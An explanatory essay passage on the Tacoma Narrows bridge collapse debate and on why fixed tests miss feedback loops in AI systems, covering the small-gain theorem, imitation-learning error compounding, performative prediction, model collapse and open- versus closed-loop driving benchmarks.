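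To check this, they moved a simulated deck back and forth at set frequencies and calculated the airflow around it using more than 100,000 small vortices. For winds between 4 and 30 metres per second, the damping was similar to the measurements in the 1941 report, though they thought some points could be wrong by 30% to 50%. In stronger winds the negative damping began to shrink, and they couldn't tell whether this was real or a fault in the computation. Their formula for the damping also fits the data, but it has four adjustable parameters, so its fit is weaker evidence than the simulation.

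### Could the structure have done it alone?

Some mathematicians have looked for the cause in the bridge itself. Engineers usually treat the force that brings the deck back to level as proportional to the angle, which is accurate only for small twists. In *Large Torsional Oscillations in Suspension Bridges Revisited*, McKenna (1999) restored the exact trigonometry and applied a weak rhythmic force to a simulated deck. When the deck started level, it twisted by only about 3 degrees. When it started at a tilt of 69 degrees, the same force kept it twisting by about 57 degrees each way. But that starting tilt was larger than any the real deck reached.

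McKenna suggested that the switch from bouncing to twisting came when the suspenders briefly went slack. In his simulation, a deck released from about 14 metres below its resting level only bounced, while one released from about 19 metres below soon began to twist violently. The real deck was rising and falling by about a metre. Arioli and Gazzola, who also favour a structural cause, note that the 1941 report records slack suspenders only after the large twisting had begun.

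Green and Unruh object that McKenna chose a force with the right frequency without explaining where it came from. They also ask why other suspension bridges, which all have the same kind of nonlinearity, stay steady in stronger winds.

Arioli and Gazzola's explanation requires no rhythmic force. They modelled the whole centre span with Tacoma's dimensions, but without wind or damping. They set the deck bouncing in one of ten wave patterns and checked whether a tiny twist would grow. The twist stayed tiny unless the energy exceeded a certain threshold, above which energy began to pass from the bounce into the twist. Arioli and Gazzola (2015) had called this an internal resonance in *A new mathematical explanation of what triggered the catastrophic torsional mode*. It occurs between two motions of one structure, so it has little in common with textbook resonance.

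For the wave patterns closest to those of the last morning, the bounce had to reach 3.3 to 3.8 metres from top to bottom before the deck would start to twist. Arioli and Gazzola think the real bounce was about that large, but most accounts put it at about 3 feet (0.9 metres). McKenna gives an amplitude of 5 feet. If that means 5 feet each way from rest, the total is 3 metres, which is close to the threshold. The structural explanation therefore depends partly on an ambiguous measurement from 1940.

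Damping is a bigger problem for Arioli and Gazzola's explanation. At the 0.54% damping that Starossek and Starossek used, a twist would shrink by half in about 20 cycles, or a minute and a half, if nothing added energy to it. The real deck twisted for about an hour, so something else must have kept it going. This does not refute Arioli and Gazzola, who claim only to explain how the twisting began.

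Berchio and Gazzola (2014), in *The role of aerodynamic forces in a mathematical model for suspension bridges*, added air forces to a simpler structural model and found that the threshold for twisting did not change. They concluded that structure and air act together, and that the structure determines when the twisting starts. But the air force they added to the twisting equation depends on the deck's vertical motion, and they left out the force proportional to the twisting speed, a₁θ′, which produces flutter. We can therefore infer little from their result about whether flutter can start a twist below the threshold.

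### A simulated bridge in a simulated wind

Song and colleagues combined the two theories. They used Arioli and Gazzola's equations for the structure and simulated the air around a full-length deck with 13.4 billion grid points. They divided the deck into 2,048 rigid slices that could each move up and down and tilt. In earlier studies, researchers had set the deck moving themselves, but here it started at rest in a wind of 18 metres per second (40 mph).

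In the simulation, vertical waves appeared first, at 0.78 Hz, somewhat higher than the recorded 0.60 to 0.63 Hz. After about 70 seconds the twisting took over, with the two halves of the span tilting in opposite directions at 0.19 Hz, close to the real frequency. Song and colleagues then reran the simulation, changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Deck held still | Vortices shed at 0.83 Hz, near the frequency of the vertical waves and over four times that of the twist |
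| Wind removed after 53 seconds | Neither motion grew any further |
| Vertical motion blocked | Twisting still grew, slightly more slowly |
| Twisting blocked | Vertical motion levelled off |
| Wind reduced to 9 metres per second (20 mph) | Twisting still grew |
| Wind reduced to 8 metres per second (18 mph) | Twist stayed below one degree |

The twist also stayed small at 6 and 2.25 metres per second. The critical value of U/(fB) therefore lies between 3.56 and 4, close to Larsen's estimate and those of several other groups.

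The structural explanation has the most difficulty accounting for the run with the vertical motion blocked, because there was no bounce to supply energy to the twist. Even in the full simulation, the vertical motion held only 846 kilojoules when the twisting began to grow quickly, about 1% of the 82.1 megajoules that Arioli and Gazzola's threshold requires in still air. A large enough bounce might still start a twist without wind, but the wind at Tacoma could start one with far less vertical motion.

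Song and colleagues point out two main limits of their simulation. They left out structural damping, so the twisting may have grown too fast. They also had to make the air far more viscous than real air to keep the computation manageable. The Reynolds number, which measures how much the air's momentum outweighs its viscosity, was 10,000 in the simulation and about 3 million at the bridge. Song and colleagues argue that this difference matters little because the air separates from the deck at its sharp edges in either case. Scanlan had called that common argument a "mostly unverified assumption". The water-tunnel tests, at a Reynolds number of 200,000, offer some reassurance because they also gave a critical speed well below the wind speed that day.

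### Why the deck had not twisted before

The critical speed is easy to work out for the real bridge. With a twisting frequency of 0.2 Hz, a deck 12 metres wide and a critical ratio of 4,

U = 4 × 0.2 × 12 = 9.6 metres per second

or about 21 mph, half the wind speed on November 7. The twisting was faster when it began, at 14 cycles a minute, which raises the answer to about 25 mph. Starossek and Starossek's 29 mph is higher again, partly because they included structural damping. MIT OpenCourseWare gives about 40 mph, but only by taking the wind on the day of the collapse as the critical speed.

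These figures are hard to reconcile with the flutter explanation. The deck had stayed still in a wind of 35 mph and, if WSDOT is right, in winds of over 50 mph. On the last morning, it was in a wind of at least 38 mph for two and a half hours before it twisted. The simulated deck took just over a minute. Flutter can grow from any small disturbance, so something must have been preventing the twist. Scanlan wrote that "some fortuitous condition" had started the twisting, and Arioli and Gazzola quote the phrase as a sign that the flutter explanation is incomplete.

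They attribute the timing to the shape of the deck's waves. In earlier months the deck usually moved in other patterns, and they calculate that the many short waves of November 7 pass energy into a twist especially fast. This would explain why the twisting followed a fairly modest bounce, but only if the bounce was large enough to cross their threshold.

Starossek and Starossek cite work by Matsumoto and colleagues (2003) on how the vertical and twisting motions interfere with each other. When Song and colleagues blocked the vertical motion in the simulation, the twist grew slightly more slowly. This result doesn't support the idea that a vigorous bounce might in principle have suppressed the twist.

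The slipped cable band is a better candidate. Until it slipped, the band tied the deck to the cable at midspan. Such a tie stiffens the deck against this twist and raises its twisting frequency, and the critical wind speed rises in proportion to that frequency. To stay stable at 42 mph, the deck would have needed a frequency of about 0.39 Hz, roughly double what observers recorded. Song and colleagues' model has no such tie, so their simulated deck resembles the real one after the band slipped, which may be why it twisted so soon.

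The band probably does not explain everything. It could only have restrained the twisting after the engineers fitted the stays, which may have been as late as October. The 1941 report, as McKenna quotes it, also mentions short spells in which the whole span tilted as one piece. A tie at midspan should have done little to prevent that motion, yet nobody had seen it before November 7 either. Still, a slipping band is compatible with flutter. The slip could have let the deck twist and given it a first push, and the wind then supplied the energy for the next hour.

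### What a motionless model can show

An engineer with a fixed model of the deck in a wind tunnel could have measured both the drag, the steady sideways push that Moisseiff had designed for, and the frequency at which the deck shed vortices. In Song and colleagues' simulation, the motionless deck shed vortices at 0.83 Hz, close to the natural frequency of one of the vertical wave patterns, so the engineer could have predicted the bounce. But the twist had a natural frequency of about 0.19 Hz, far below the shedding frequency, so an engineer looking for resonance would have concluded that the deck was safe from twisting.

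Negative damping can't show up in such a test because the force involved is a₁θ′, and θ′ is zero when the deck is still, however large a₁ is. The airflow is different too. According to Green and Unruh, when the deck is motionless, vortices of equal strength sit behind the upwind girder on the top and bottom of the deck. They start to drift only when the deck moves.

Structural calculations would not have revealed the danger either. Starossek and Starossek calculated that a streamlined deck with the same weight and stiffness as Tacoma's would have a critical speed of 37.5 metres per second, or 84 mph. A calculation of strength under static loads would give similar results for both decks, but Tacoma's would flutter at about a third of that wind speed.

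Experimenters can test for negative damping by moving a model in a chosen way instead of letting it swing freely. Green and Unruh did this with a simulated deck and calculated whether the air helped or resisted the motion. But the method covers only the motions an experimenter thinks to try. Before the collapse, the engineers at Tacoma had seen the real deck move only up and down, so they might not have thought to try twisting.

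## What theory says a fixed test can reveal about a loop

Engineers at Tacoma could not have found negative damping with a model of the deck that never moved. Similarly, fixed tests of AI systems can measure how a system responds to an input, but not how users, tools or other AI systems respond to its output. Whether a deviation grows in the loop depends on both responses.

### One test result, two outcomes

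Suppose a homeowner's guess at the value of their house is $10,000 too high, and they ask an AI assistant what it is worth. The assistant gives a figure $9,000 too high, so it passes on 0.9 of the error. This encourages the homeowner, whose next guess is $10,800 too high, or 1.2 times the assistant's error. The loop gain is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so the error doubles to roughly $20,000 in about nine rounds. A more cautious homeowner adopts the assistant's figure each time, so their next guess has 1.0 times the assistant's error. The loop gain is then 0.9, and the error falls to about $3,900 after nine rounds.

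A tester can measure the 0.9 by giving the assistant a prepared question that contains an inflated guess. The result is the same for both homeowners because neither takes part in the test.

| Homeowner returns | Loop gain | $10,000 error after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times the error | 0.45 | less than a cent |
| 1.0 times | 0.90 | $1,200 |
| 1.1 times | 0.99 | $8,200 |
| 1.2 times | 1.08 | $46,600 |
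| 1.5 times | 1.35 | $4 million |

The assistant passes on 0.9 of the error in every row. Nobody would let the last error reach $4 million, but a homeowner might well act on a much smaller one. The fixed test shows that, with this assistant, errors shrink as long as the homeowner returns less than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times the error they receive. Finding out whether homeowners stay below that threshold requires studying them.

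Most benchmarks don't even measure the 0.9. They use correct inputs and count wrong answers, which shows how often the system introduces an error but not how much of an existing error it passes on. To measure that, testers have to put errors in the input and check how much of each remains in the output.

The two halves of the loop may also depend on each other. Suppose developers improve the assistant so that it passes on 0.85 of an error instead of 0.9, but people trust the new version more and return 1.2 times the error instead of 1.1. The fixed test shows an improvement, but the loop gain has risen from 0.99 to 1.02.

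### The small-gain theorem

The homeowner example reduces each half of the loop to one number. Real systems respond more strongly to some inputs than to others, and often after a delay. Zames (1966) proved in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* that, even in such systems, signals in the closed loop stay bounded if the gain around the opened loop is less than one.

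Engineers now call this the small-gain theorem. *Input–Output Stability*, a handbook chapter by Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011), states it for a loop of two parts. Each part must have a finite gain, meaning there is a limit to how many times larger its output can be than its input. If the two gains multiply to less than one, the loop is stable, so a limited disturbance from outside can cause only a limited deviation inside.

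The main step of the argument is short. Call the two gains g₁ and g₂, the size of the outside disturbance d, and the size of the deviation at the system's input x. That deviation consists of the disturbance plus whatever comes back round the loop, so

x ≤ d + g₁g₂x

If g₁g₂ is less than 1, this rearranges to

x ≤ d / (1 − g₁g₂)

With a loop gain of 0.5, feedback can at most double the disturbance. The limit rises to ten times the disturbance at a gain of 0.9, and a hundred times at 0.99. At a gain of 1 or more, the formula gives no limit.

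To use the theorem, engineers need the gain of each half of the loop, in the same units. The unit is dollars of error for the homeowner, but it is much less obvious for a chatbot that flatters its users. The gain is also a worst case, which *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization* (2020) defines as the largest possible ratio of a system's total output energy to its total input energy. A fixed test can't establish this maximum by trying examples, because even if the highest ratio among a thousand prompts is 0.9, the next prompt might give 1.3.

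*Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning* is about a learned controller in a loop with the system it controls, a setting where the theorem is practical. Engineers can calculate a limit on a neural network's gain from its weights, and often a limit on a machine's gain from its equations of motion. No one has comparable equations for how a homeowner responds to a chatbot. Even if they did, the worst-case gain over all possible users would probably be enormous, because somebody will react wildly to a small change in wording. The theorem is therefore unlikely to certify a chatbot as stable, but it does show that the missing measurement is how strongly users react to changes in the chatbot's replies.

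A loop that fails the small-gain check may still be stable, because stability depends on the timing of the feedback as well as its size. Large adjustments to a shower are safe if the water responds at once, but if the hot water takes ten seconds to arrive, the same adjustments make the temperature swing between scalding and freezing. *Compositional small-gain and small-phase stability analysis* (2026) shows that a linear system's loop is stable if, at every frequency, either the gain is small enough or the timing is favourable enough. It also gives a method for checking a large system one loop at a time, starting from its smallest parts. This method might suit AI agents with many components if someone could measure each component's gain.

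### Errors that compound over a long task

In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Developers can test it by checking how often it agrees with the expert in recorded situations. But when the program acts for itself, its actions determine which situations come next. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors can compound as a result. Their upper bound on how much worse the program can perform than the expert grows with the square of the task's length.

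Suppose that in situations the expert would have reached, the program makes a mistake with probability e at each step. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and it gets every later step wrong too. In a task of T steps, a mistake at step 1 spoils T steps, a mistake at step 2 spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is then at most

e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2

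which is of order eT². The table shows what this means for a program that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time, so that e is 0.001.

| Steps in the task | Expected wrong steps if it recovers at once | If it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

A program that recovers from its mistakes and one that doesn't can both score 99.9% on the expert's recordings. The difference hardly matters for a task of ten steps. Over a thousand steps, on average, the program that recovers makes one mistake, while the other goes wrong for more than a third of the task.

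Loop gain explains the square. Suppose every step adds a small new deviation and carries over a share g of the old one, where g is the loop gain. If g is below 1, the deviation levels off and the total error grows in proportion to T. If g is exactly 1, nothing fades, so the deviation grows steadily and the total error grows as T². If g is above 1, the total error grows exponentially until it reaches the maximum the task allows.

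Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The first version of the program learns from the expert's recordings. The researchers run it, record the situations it reaches, and ask the expert what to do in each one. They add the answers to the data, train a new version on everything collected so far, and repeat. Each round is in effect a closed-loop test whose results become training data.

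With enough rounds, the extra cost falls to about uTe, where e is now the error rate in situations the program itself reaches. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. When an expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant, and the total cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If the effects of a mistake fade by a factor g at each step, u is of order 1/(1 − g), the same expression as in the small-gain argument. When even the expert can't undo a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

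Ross and colleagues tried this in a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space, where a program learned to steer from a human player. With ordinary imitation, recording more laps did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were very similar, so they contained little about how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which added about one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

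In *Super Mario Bros.*, the ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles. The expert it copied, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings had no examples of what to do right next to one. The program trained with DAgger also got stuck there in early rounds, but then learned from the expert's answers how to get out.

DAgger helped much less with handwriting recognition, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. The program read each word letter by letter, using its previous guess to help predict the next letter. That guess was only a small part of each input, so DAgger had little feedback to correct.

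### Better and worse than the square

The eT² figure is a worst case, and ordinary imitation can do much better. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied programs trained with the logarithmic loss, which depends on the probability the program gave to the expert's choice. Suppose the expert follows one fixed rule at every step, always making the same choice in the same situation, and the program can represent that rule. For a given number of demonstrations, the gap between the program's performance and the expert's then grows in proportion to T, even without DAgger.

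In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap to the expert once scores were adjusted for length. Results for a simplified form of text generation were similar but less clear-cut. This is fairly good news for language models, which are commonly trained with this loss, but it does not make the fixed-test score more informative. Foster and colleagues prove that good training tends to avoid the worst case, but someone who knows only a program's error rate e on the expert's recordings cannot rule out a gap of eT².

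When actions are continuous quantities, such as a steering angle, the worst-case error grows much faster than T². *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs tasks in which the error in use exceeds the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows as 1.05 to the power T, up to a cap. The factor is about 130 over 100 steps and 17,000 over 200. On these tasks, this happens to any learner that produces a simple, smooth rule and can't practise in the real environment.

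The tasks look harmless because disturbances die away quickly whether the expert acts or nobody does. In a simulation of one such task, a controller that did nothing made larger errors at first than the learned controllers, but its errors did not accumulate, and it ended with smaller errors than any of them.

Action chunking can reduce the problem by having the program carry out several actions in a row before looking at the situation again, so it goes round the loop fewer times. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines this remedy and a second one, demonstrations that deliberately explore a wider range of situations. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that ordinary imitation works well if the expert's data are spread out enough. A developer could therefore learn something without closing the loop, by checking whether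 the test data include situations slightly off the expert's usual path.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Retraining can also create feedback. People react to a model, their behaviour becomes new data, and developers fit the next model to that data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower more interest because it predicts a high risk of default. The higher payments make default more likely.

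Machine learning normally assumes a fixed source of data, D. A model's risk is its average loss, or penalty for error, on examples from D. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(M), the data that result from deploying model M:

Ordinary risk of M = average loss of M on data from D

Performative risk of M = average loss of M on data from D(M)

This gives "the best model" two meanings. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

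Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds a fifth of a point to the chance of heads. There is also a mirror-image coin that favours tails. The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. These numbers are illustrative, but the formulas behind the table are theirs.

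| Forecast of heads | Actual chance once published | Loss on old data | Loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, best on old data | 74% | 0.210 | 0.194 |
| 75%, stable | 75% | 0.213 | 0.188 |
| 83%, optimal | 77% | 0.228 | 0.183 |

The fixed test ranks the three forecasts in the reverse of their order in use. The 83% forecast is too high even for the coin it creates, but it does best in use because it makes the coin more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this steering, as opposed to learning, in their survey *Performative Prediction*. A video platform could likewise lower its performative risk by pushing viewers towards predictable tastes, so a low performative risk is not necessarily good for the people whose behaviour the model predicts.

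### When retraining settles down

An app that predicts attendance at a street market shows when repeated retraining converges. Suppose that 100 people come on average if there is no forecast, and that each person in the forecast changes attendance by s people:

average attendance = 100 + s × forecast

The value of s is positive if crowds attract people and negative if crowds deter them. The first forecast is 100 because the developers fit it to old records. After each market, they retrain the model on the new attendance.

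| s | Successive forecasts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100, 150, 175, 187.5 | settles at 200 |
| 1.1 | 100, 210, 331, 464 | keeps growing |
| −0.5 | 100, 50, 75, 62.5 | settles at about 67 |
| −1 | 100, 0, 100, 0 | alternates for ever |

The forecast of 100 is the best possible on the old records in all four cases. What happens next depends on the loop gain, s, which those records don't contain. Retraining converges when s is between −1 and 1, and the stable forecast is then 100/(1 − s).

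Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version, with three quantities. The sensitivity ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. (In the market, it is the size of s.) The smoothness β limits how strongly a change in the data can pull on the model during training. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

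εβ/γ < 1

and each round shrinks the remaining distance to it by at least this factor. For the market, with squared error as the loss, β and γ are equal, which leaves the condition that s is less than 1 in size. If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never converge.

It is easier to guarantee that a self-confirming forecast exists than that retraining will reach it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the existence result to the 1950s, when the economists Grunberg and Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon asked whether a public forecast could come true. They showed that at least one self-confirming forecast exists if the outcome stays within limits and changes continuously with the forecast. In the last row of the market table, that forecast is 50, but retraining from 100 never reaches it.

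A loop that has settled may still be harmful. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces contain no evidence that a different model would be better. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes two hospital models. One predicts which patients will need to return to hospital, and staff give those patients extra care. If the care works, they don't return, and the prediction looks wrong. The other predicts which patients will die, and doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from them, so the model looks accurate if they die as a result. Developers who judged the two models by their accuracy after release would prefer the harmful one.

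Later work has made the theory more realistic. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates it in terms of a model's predictions instead of its internal parameters. This makes sense because people react to what a model predicts, and two networks with different weights can make the same predictions. In the original framework, the environment's reaction also depends only on the current model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, surveys extensions in which earlier models matter too, which is closer to the case of a user who has relied on an assistant for a year.

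Kehrenberg and colleagues also explain why the optimal model is hard to find. Developers can check that a model is stable using only the data it produces, but to check that it is optimal, they have to compare it with every other model, each on the data that model would have produced. If they know the environment's response well enough to simulate it, they can make this comparison without deploying anything. Otherwise they have to deploy models to learn how the environment responds.

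### Measuring the environment's half

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, propose estimating the response with small experiments. Developers deploy several slightly different versions of a model at once and compare the resulting data. A company could, for instance, try slightly different prices in different local markets. Li and colleagues use the comparison to estimate how much a change in the current model alters the next one, which is the loop gain of retraining.

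In the market example, the app could forecast 150 people in some towns and 160 in others. If 175 people come on average in the first group and 180 in the second, s is 0.5. If attendance varies by about 30 from day to day, that five-person difference is hard to detect, and the developers need around 1,800 market days with each forecast to measure s to within about 0.1.

The method requires an altered version of the model for every parameter. That is manageable for a tax rate or a credit cutoff, the kinds of policy Li and colleagues have in mind, but impossible for a language model with billions of weights. A chatbot's developers would have to pick a few traits to vary, such as how readily it agrees with users, and would learn nothing about traits they hadn't thought to vary.

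### Model collapse and the original data

Retraining can go wrong even when no person reacts to the model. Shumailov and colleagues described one such failure, model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024. When each generation of a generative model learned only from the previous generation's output, rare kinds of data disappeared first, and quality deteriorated.

For example, a program might estimate the average height of a population from 100 people, where heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm. Its typical error is 1 cm. It then generates 100 artificial heights around its estimate, and the next program learns only from those. The second program inherits all of the first one's error and adds its own. The loop gain is exactly 1, so errors never fade, and after 100 generations the typical error is 10 cm. If each program also estimates the spread of heights in the usual way, the variance shrinks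 by about 1% per generation on average. After 100 generations, about 37% of the variance is left, and very tall and very short people have almost vanished from the data.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse depends on discarding the old data. If each generation is trained on the original data plus all the artificial data so far, the errors stay bounded. In the height example, generation k contributes 1/k of the pool, so its new error is scaled by 1/k. The squares of these fractions add up to less than 1.65 however many generations follow, which keeps the typical error in the average below 1.3 cm. Keeping a constant share of original data in every training set also bounds the error. If that share is 10%, 90% of each generation's error carries over to the next.

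This is a convincing reply to the most alarming version of model collapse, in which developers replace all their data each time. It requires developers to keep using the original data while the full pool grows with every generation. They can also detect collapse with a fixed test, as long as it consists of original data. Comparing the hundredth program with the original 100 people would show that it was wrong, while comparing it with its own training data would not.

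The remedy works less well when people react to the model, because their reactions make the original data out of date. Suppose the developers of the market app always take half of their training data from the old records. With s at 1.1, this stops the forecasts from growing without limit, but they settle at 222 when 344 people actually come.

### If most loops are damped

Most loops probably die out by themselves, and a developer could argue that fixed tests are therefore good enough. People correct many of the mistakes they notice, extra care prevents some of the readmissions that a hospital's model predicts, and the results of Foster and colleagues suggest that well-trained imitators often avoid the worst case. If the measured loop gain is 0.5, feedback will at most double the errors the system creates, so a fixed test of those errors is a reasonable guide to what will happen in use.

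But the fixed test can't supply that 0.5, so the developer has to get it from closed-loop tests or from experience with similar systems. The developer needs an actual number because even a damped loop can amplify errors greatly. With a gain of 0.99, a small error repeated on every pass can build up to a hundred times its size.

Damping also depends on which parts are combined. Teel and colleagues point out that two stable parts can form an unstable loop, and Simchowitz and colleagues prove that swapping two controllers can be enough to cause this. In a simple numerical example, two machines each lose half of any deviation at every step if left alone. A push to the right moves the first machine right and the second machine left. Controller A responds to every deviation with an equal push in the opposite direction. On the first machine this leaves 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 of the deviation, so the deviation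 changes sides and halves at each step. On the second it leaves 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the deviation grows by half at each step. Controller B pushes in the same direction as the deviation, so it stabilizes the second machine and destabilizes the first.

A fixed test of controller A gives the same result no matter which machine A will control. For an AI system, a new group of users or an updated tool could act as a different machine, so a loop that was damped last year may not be damped now. Conditions can also change the damping when the parts stay the same, as the wind did at Tacoma.

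Averages can hide the loops that matter most, those in which errors grow. Suppose an assistant passes on 0.9 of an error, 99% of its users return 0.9 times what they receive, and the other 1% return 1.3 times. The average user returns 0.904 times, which gives a loop gain of 0.81, so an error would shrink each round. But for the 1%, the gain is 1.17, and an error would grow about 2,500-fold in 50 rounds if nothing stopped it. A closed-loop test with a few dozen typical users would probably include no one from that 1%.

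## Driving systems scored on recordings and in closed loop

Driving offers unusually direct evidence about feedback, because researchers can test the same program with and without it. A planner is the part of a self-driving system that plans the car's path over the next few seconds. In a fixed test, researchers give the planner recordings and compare its plans with what the recorded driver did. In a closed-loop test, the planner steers a simulated car, so its errors affect its later inputs. A simulator can calculate the environment's response fairly well, because that response depends mostly on the car's mechanics and the shape of the road.

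### Steering error and crashes

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 neural networks to steer in CARLA, a simulator of city driving. The networks learned from up to 80 hours of driving by an automated expert with access to the exact position of everything in the simulated town. The researchers measured each network's steering error on recordings of the expert, then tested it on 25 trips in a town and weather new to it.

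Among the half of the networks with the lowest error, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39, so error accounted for about 15% of the variation in completion rates. Leaving out the worse half probably lowered the correlation, since correlations tend to shrink when the range of values is narrower. Two networks had similar errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A brief mistake in a turn can put a car off the road but hardly affects an error averaged over hours of recordings.

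Codevilla and colleagues also found that better recordings made the fixed test more informative. The correlation rose to 0.54 with recordings in which they had nudged the expert's steering, and to 0.77 with images from extra cameras angled 30 degrees to each side. The view from a side camera resembles the view from a car that has drifted off its heading, so these images tested whether a network would steer back. Changing the measure helped too. The network with the lowest squared error was the best driver in 6 of 12 comparisons, while the network whose steering was least often off by more than a tenth was the best driver in 10.

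### Opposite rankings on nuPlan

nuPlan is a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. It gives planners an exact map and the true positions of other vehicles, so mistakes in reading camera images play no part. The fixed score depends on how closely a planner's predicted path over 8 seconds matches the human driver's. For the closed-loop score, the planner drives for 15 seconds and loses points for collisions, leaving the road or making little progress. Other cars either replay their recorded paths or react to the planner's car. The table shows results from Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*.

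| Planner | Fixed score | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

IDM, a rule more than twenty years old, follows the centre of a lane and keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. It scored lowest on recordings but drove better in closed loop than every purely learned planner. PDM-Open, a small neural network that extends the car's recent motion along the lane, scored highest on recordings but drove worse than IDM in closed loop.

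Only part of this reversal comes from feedback. Another part comes from a fault in the fixed test's scoring, which penalizes IDM for picking a different lane from the human driver even if that lane is just as safe. PDM-Open's failure is closer to the one at Tacoma, because in the closed loop it extrapolates its own small errors until the car leaves the road.

PDM-Hybrid shows that the fixed score can improve when the driving does not. It takes PDM-Closed's plan and lets a neural network adjust the part more than 2 seconds ahead. The simulator's steering controller uses only the first 2 seconds, so the car drives exactly as it does with PDM-Closed, but the fixed score rises from 42 to 84. When Dauner and colleagues let the network adjust the first 2 seconds as well, the fixed score rose to 87 and the closed-loop score in reacting traffic fell from 92 to 58.

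*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, warns that the reacting cars follow a rule much like IDM's, which may favour the IDM planner. The advantage can't be large, because IDM scores about the same when the other cars replay their recorded paths. The score of the recorded human drive drops from 94 to 80 in reacting traffic, probably because a recording can't respond to cars that no longer behave as they did when it was made.

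### Planning without looking at the road

Dauner and colleagues also gave PDM-Open only the car's current position, speed and acceleration. It still scored 69 on the fixed test, far above IDM's 38, but only about 50 in the closed loop. Adding two seconds of past motion raised the fixed score to 72 but lowered the closed-loop score in reacting traffic to 38.

Researchers found the same weakness in nuScenes, a collection of recordings that many used to compare planners. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) describes a small network with no camera input. Its input was 21 numbers representing the car's recent motion, its speed, its acceleration and a command to turn or go straight. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), the network's paths were as close to the human driver's as those of the best planners of the time. About 75% of the scenes were simple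 straight driving. The command also revealed part of the human driver's path, because it was "turn right" whenever the driver's car went on to move more than 2 metres to the right within 3 seconds.

Planners that use cameras also relied on speed. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025), the error of the well-known planner VAD rose by more than 800% when its speed input was zero.

In a recording, the car's speed is a good predictor of what the driver will do next because a human chose it after looking at the road. If the driver has started braking for a pedestrian, a planner can predict more braking without detecting the pedestrian. Once the planner is driving, the speed reflects only the planner's earlier decisions, so the planner may continue whatever it was already doing.

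### Repairing the fixed test

The NAVSIM benchmark of 2024 kept the recordings but dropped the scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. A planner that only held its speed and direction scored 79% on the full data and 22% on the remaining scenes, while the human drivers' score rose from 91% to 95%. NAVSIM also replaced the measure of distance from the human's path with a simulation that follows each plan for 4 seconds on a simplified map and checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. A network without cameras scored 65.6, while planners with cameras scored about 84. The test was still open-loop because each planner planned only once per scene and the other cars replayed their recorded paths.

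*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes NAVSIM's second version, which also tests whether a planner can recover from being slightly off course. Before testing any planner, the researchers generated images from positions around the place the human driver reached after 4 seconds, including positions up to 2 metres to either side. A planner first plans from the real recording, then from each of these generated views. The views closest to where its first plan would have taken the car count most towards its score. The test is still largely fixed, because every planner gets the same inputs.

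Across 83 planners, the new score accounted for 80% of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best test without the displaced views. It needed about 13 plans per scene, while the simulator needed 80. Cao and colleagues also checked whether flaws in the generated images caused the lower scores. One planner scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on generated images from the same positions, and 44.2 on generated images from displaced positions, so most of its drop came from being off course.

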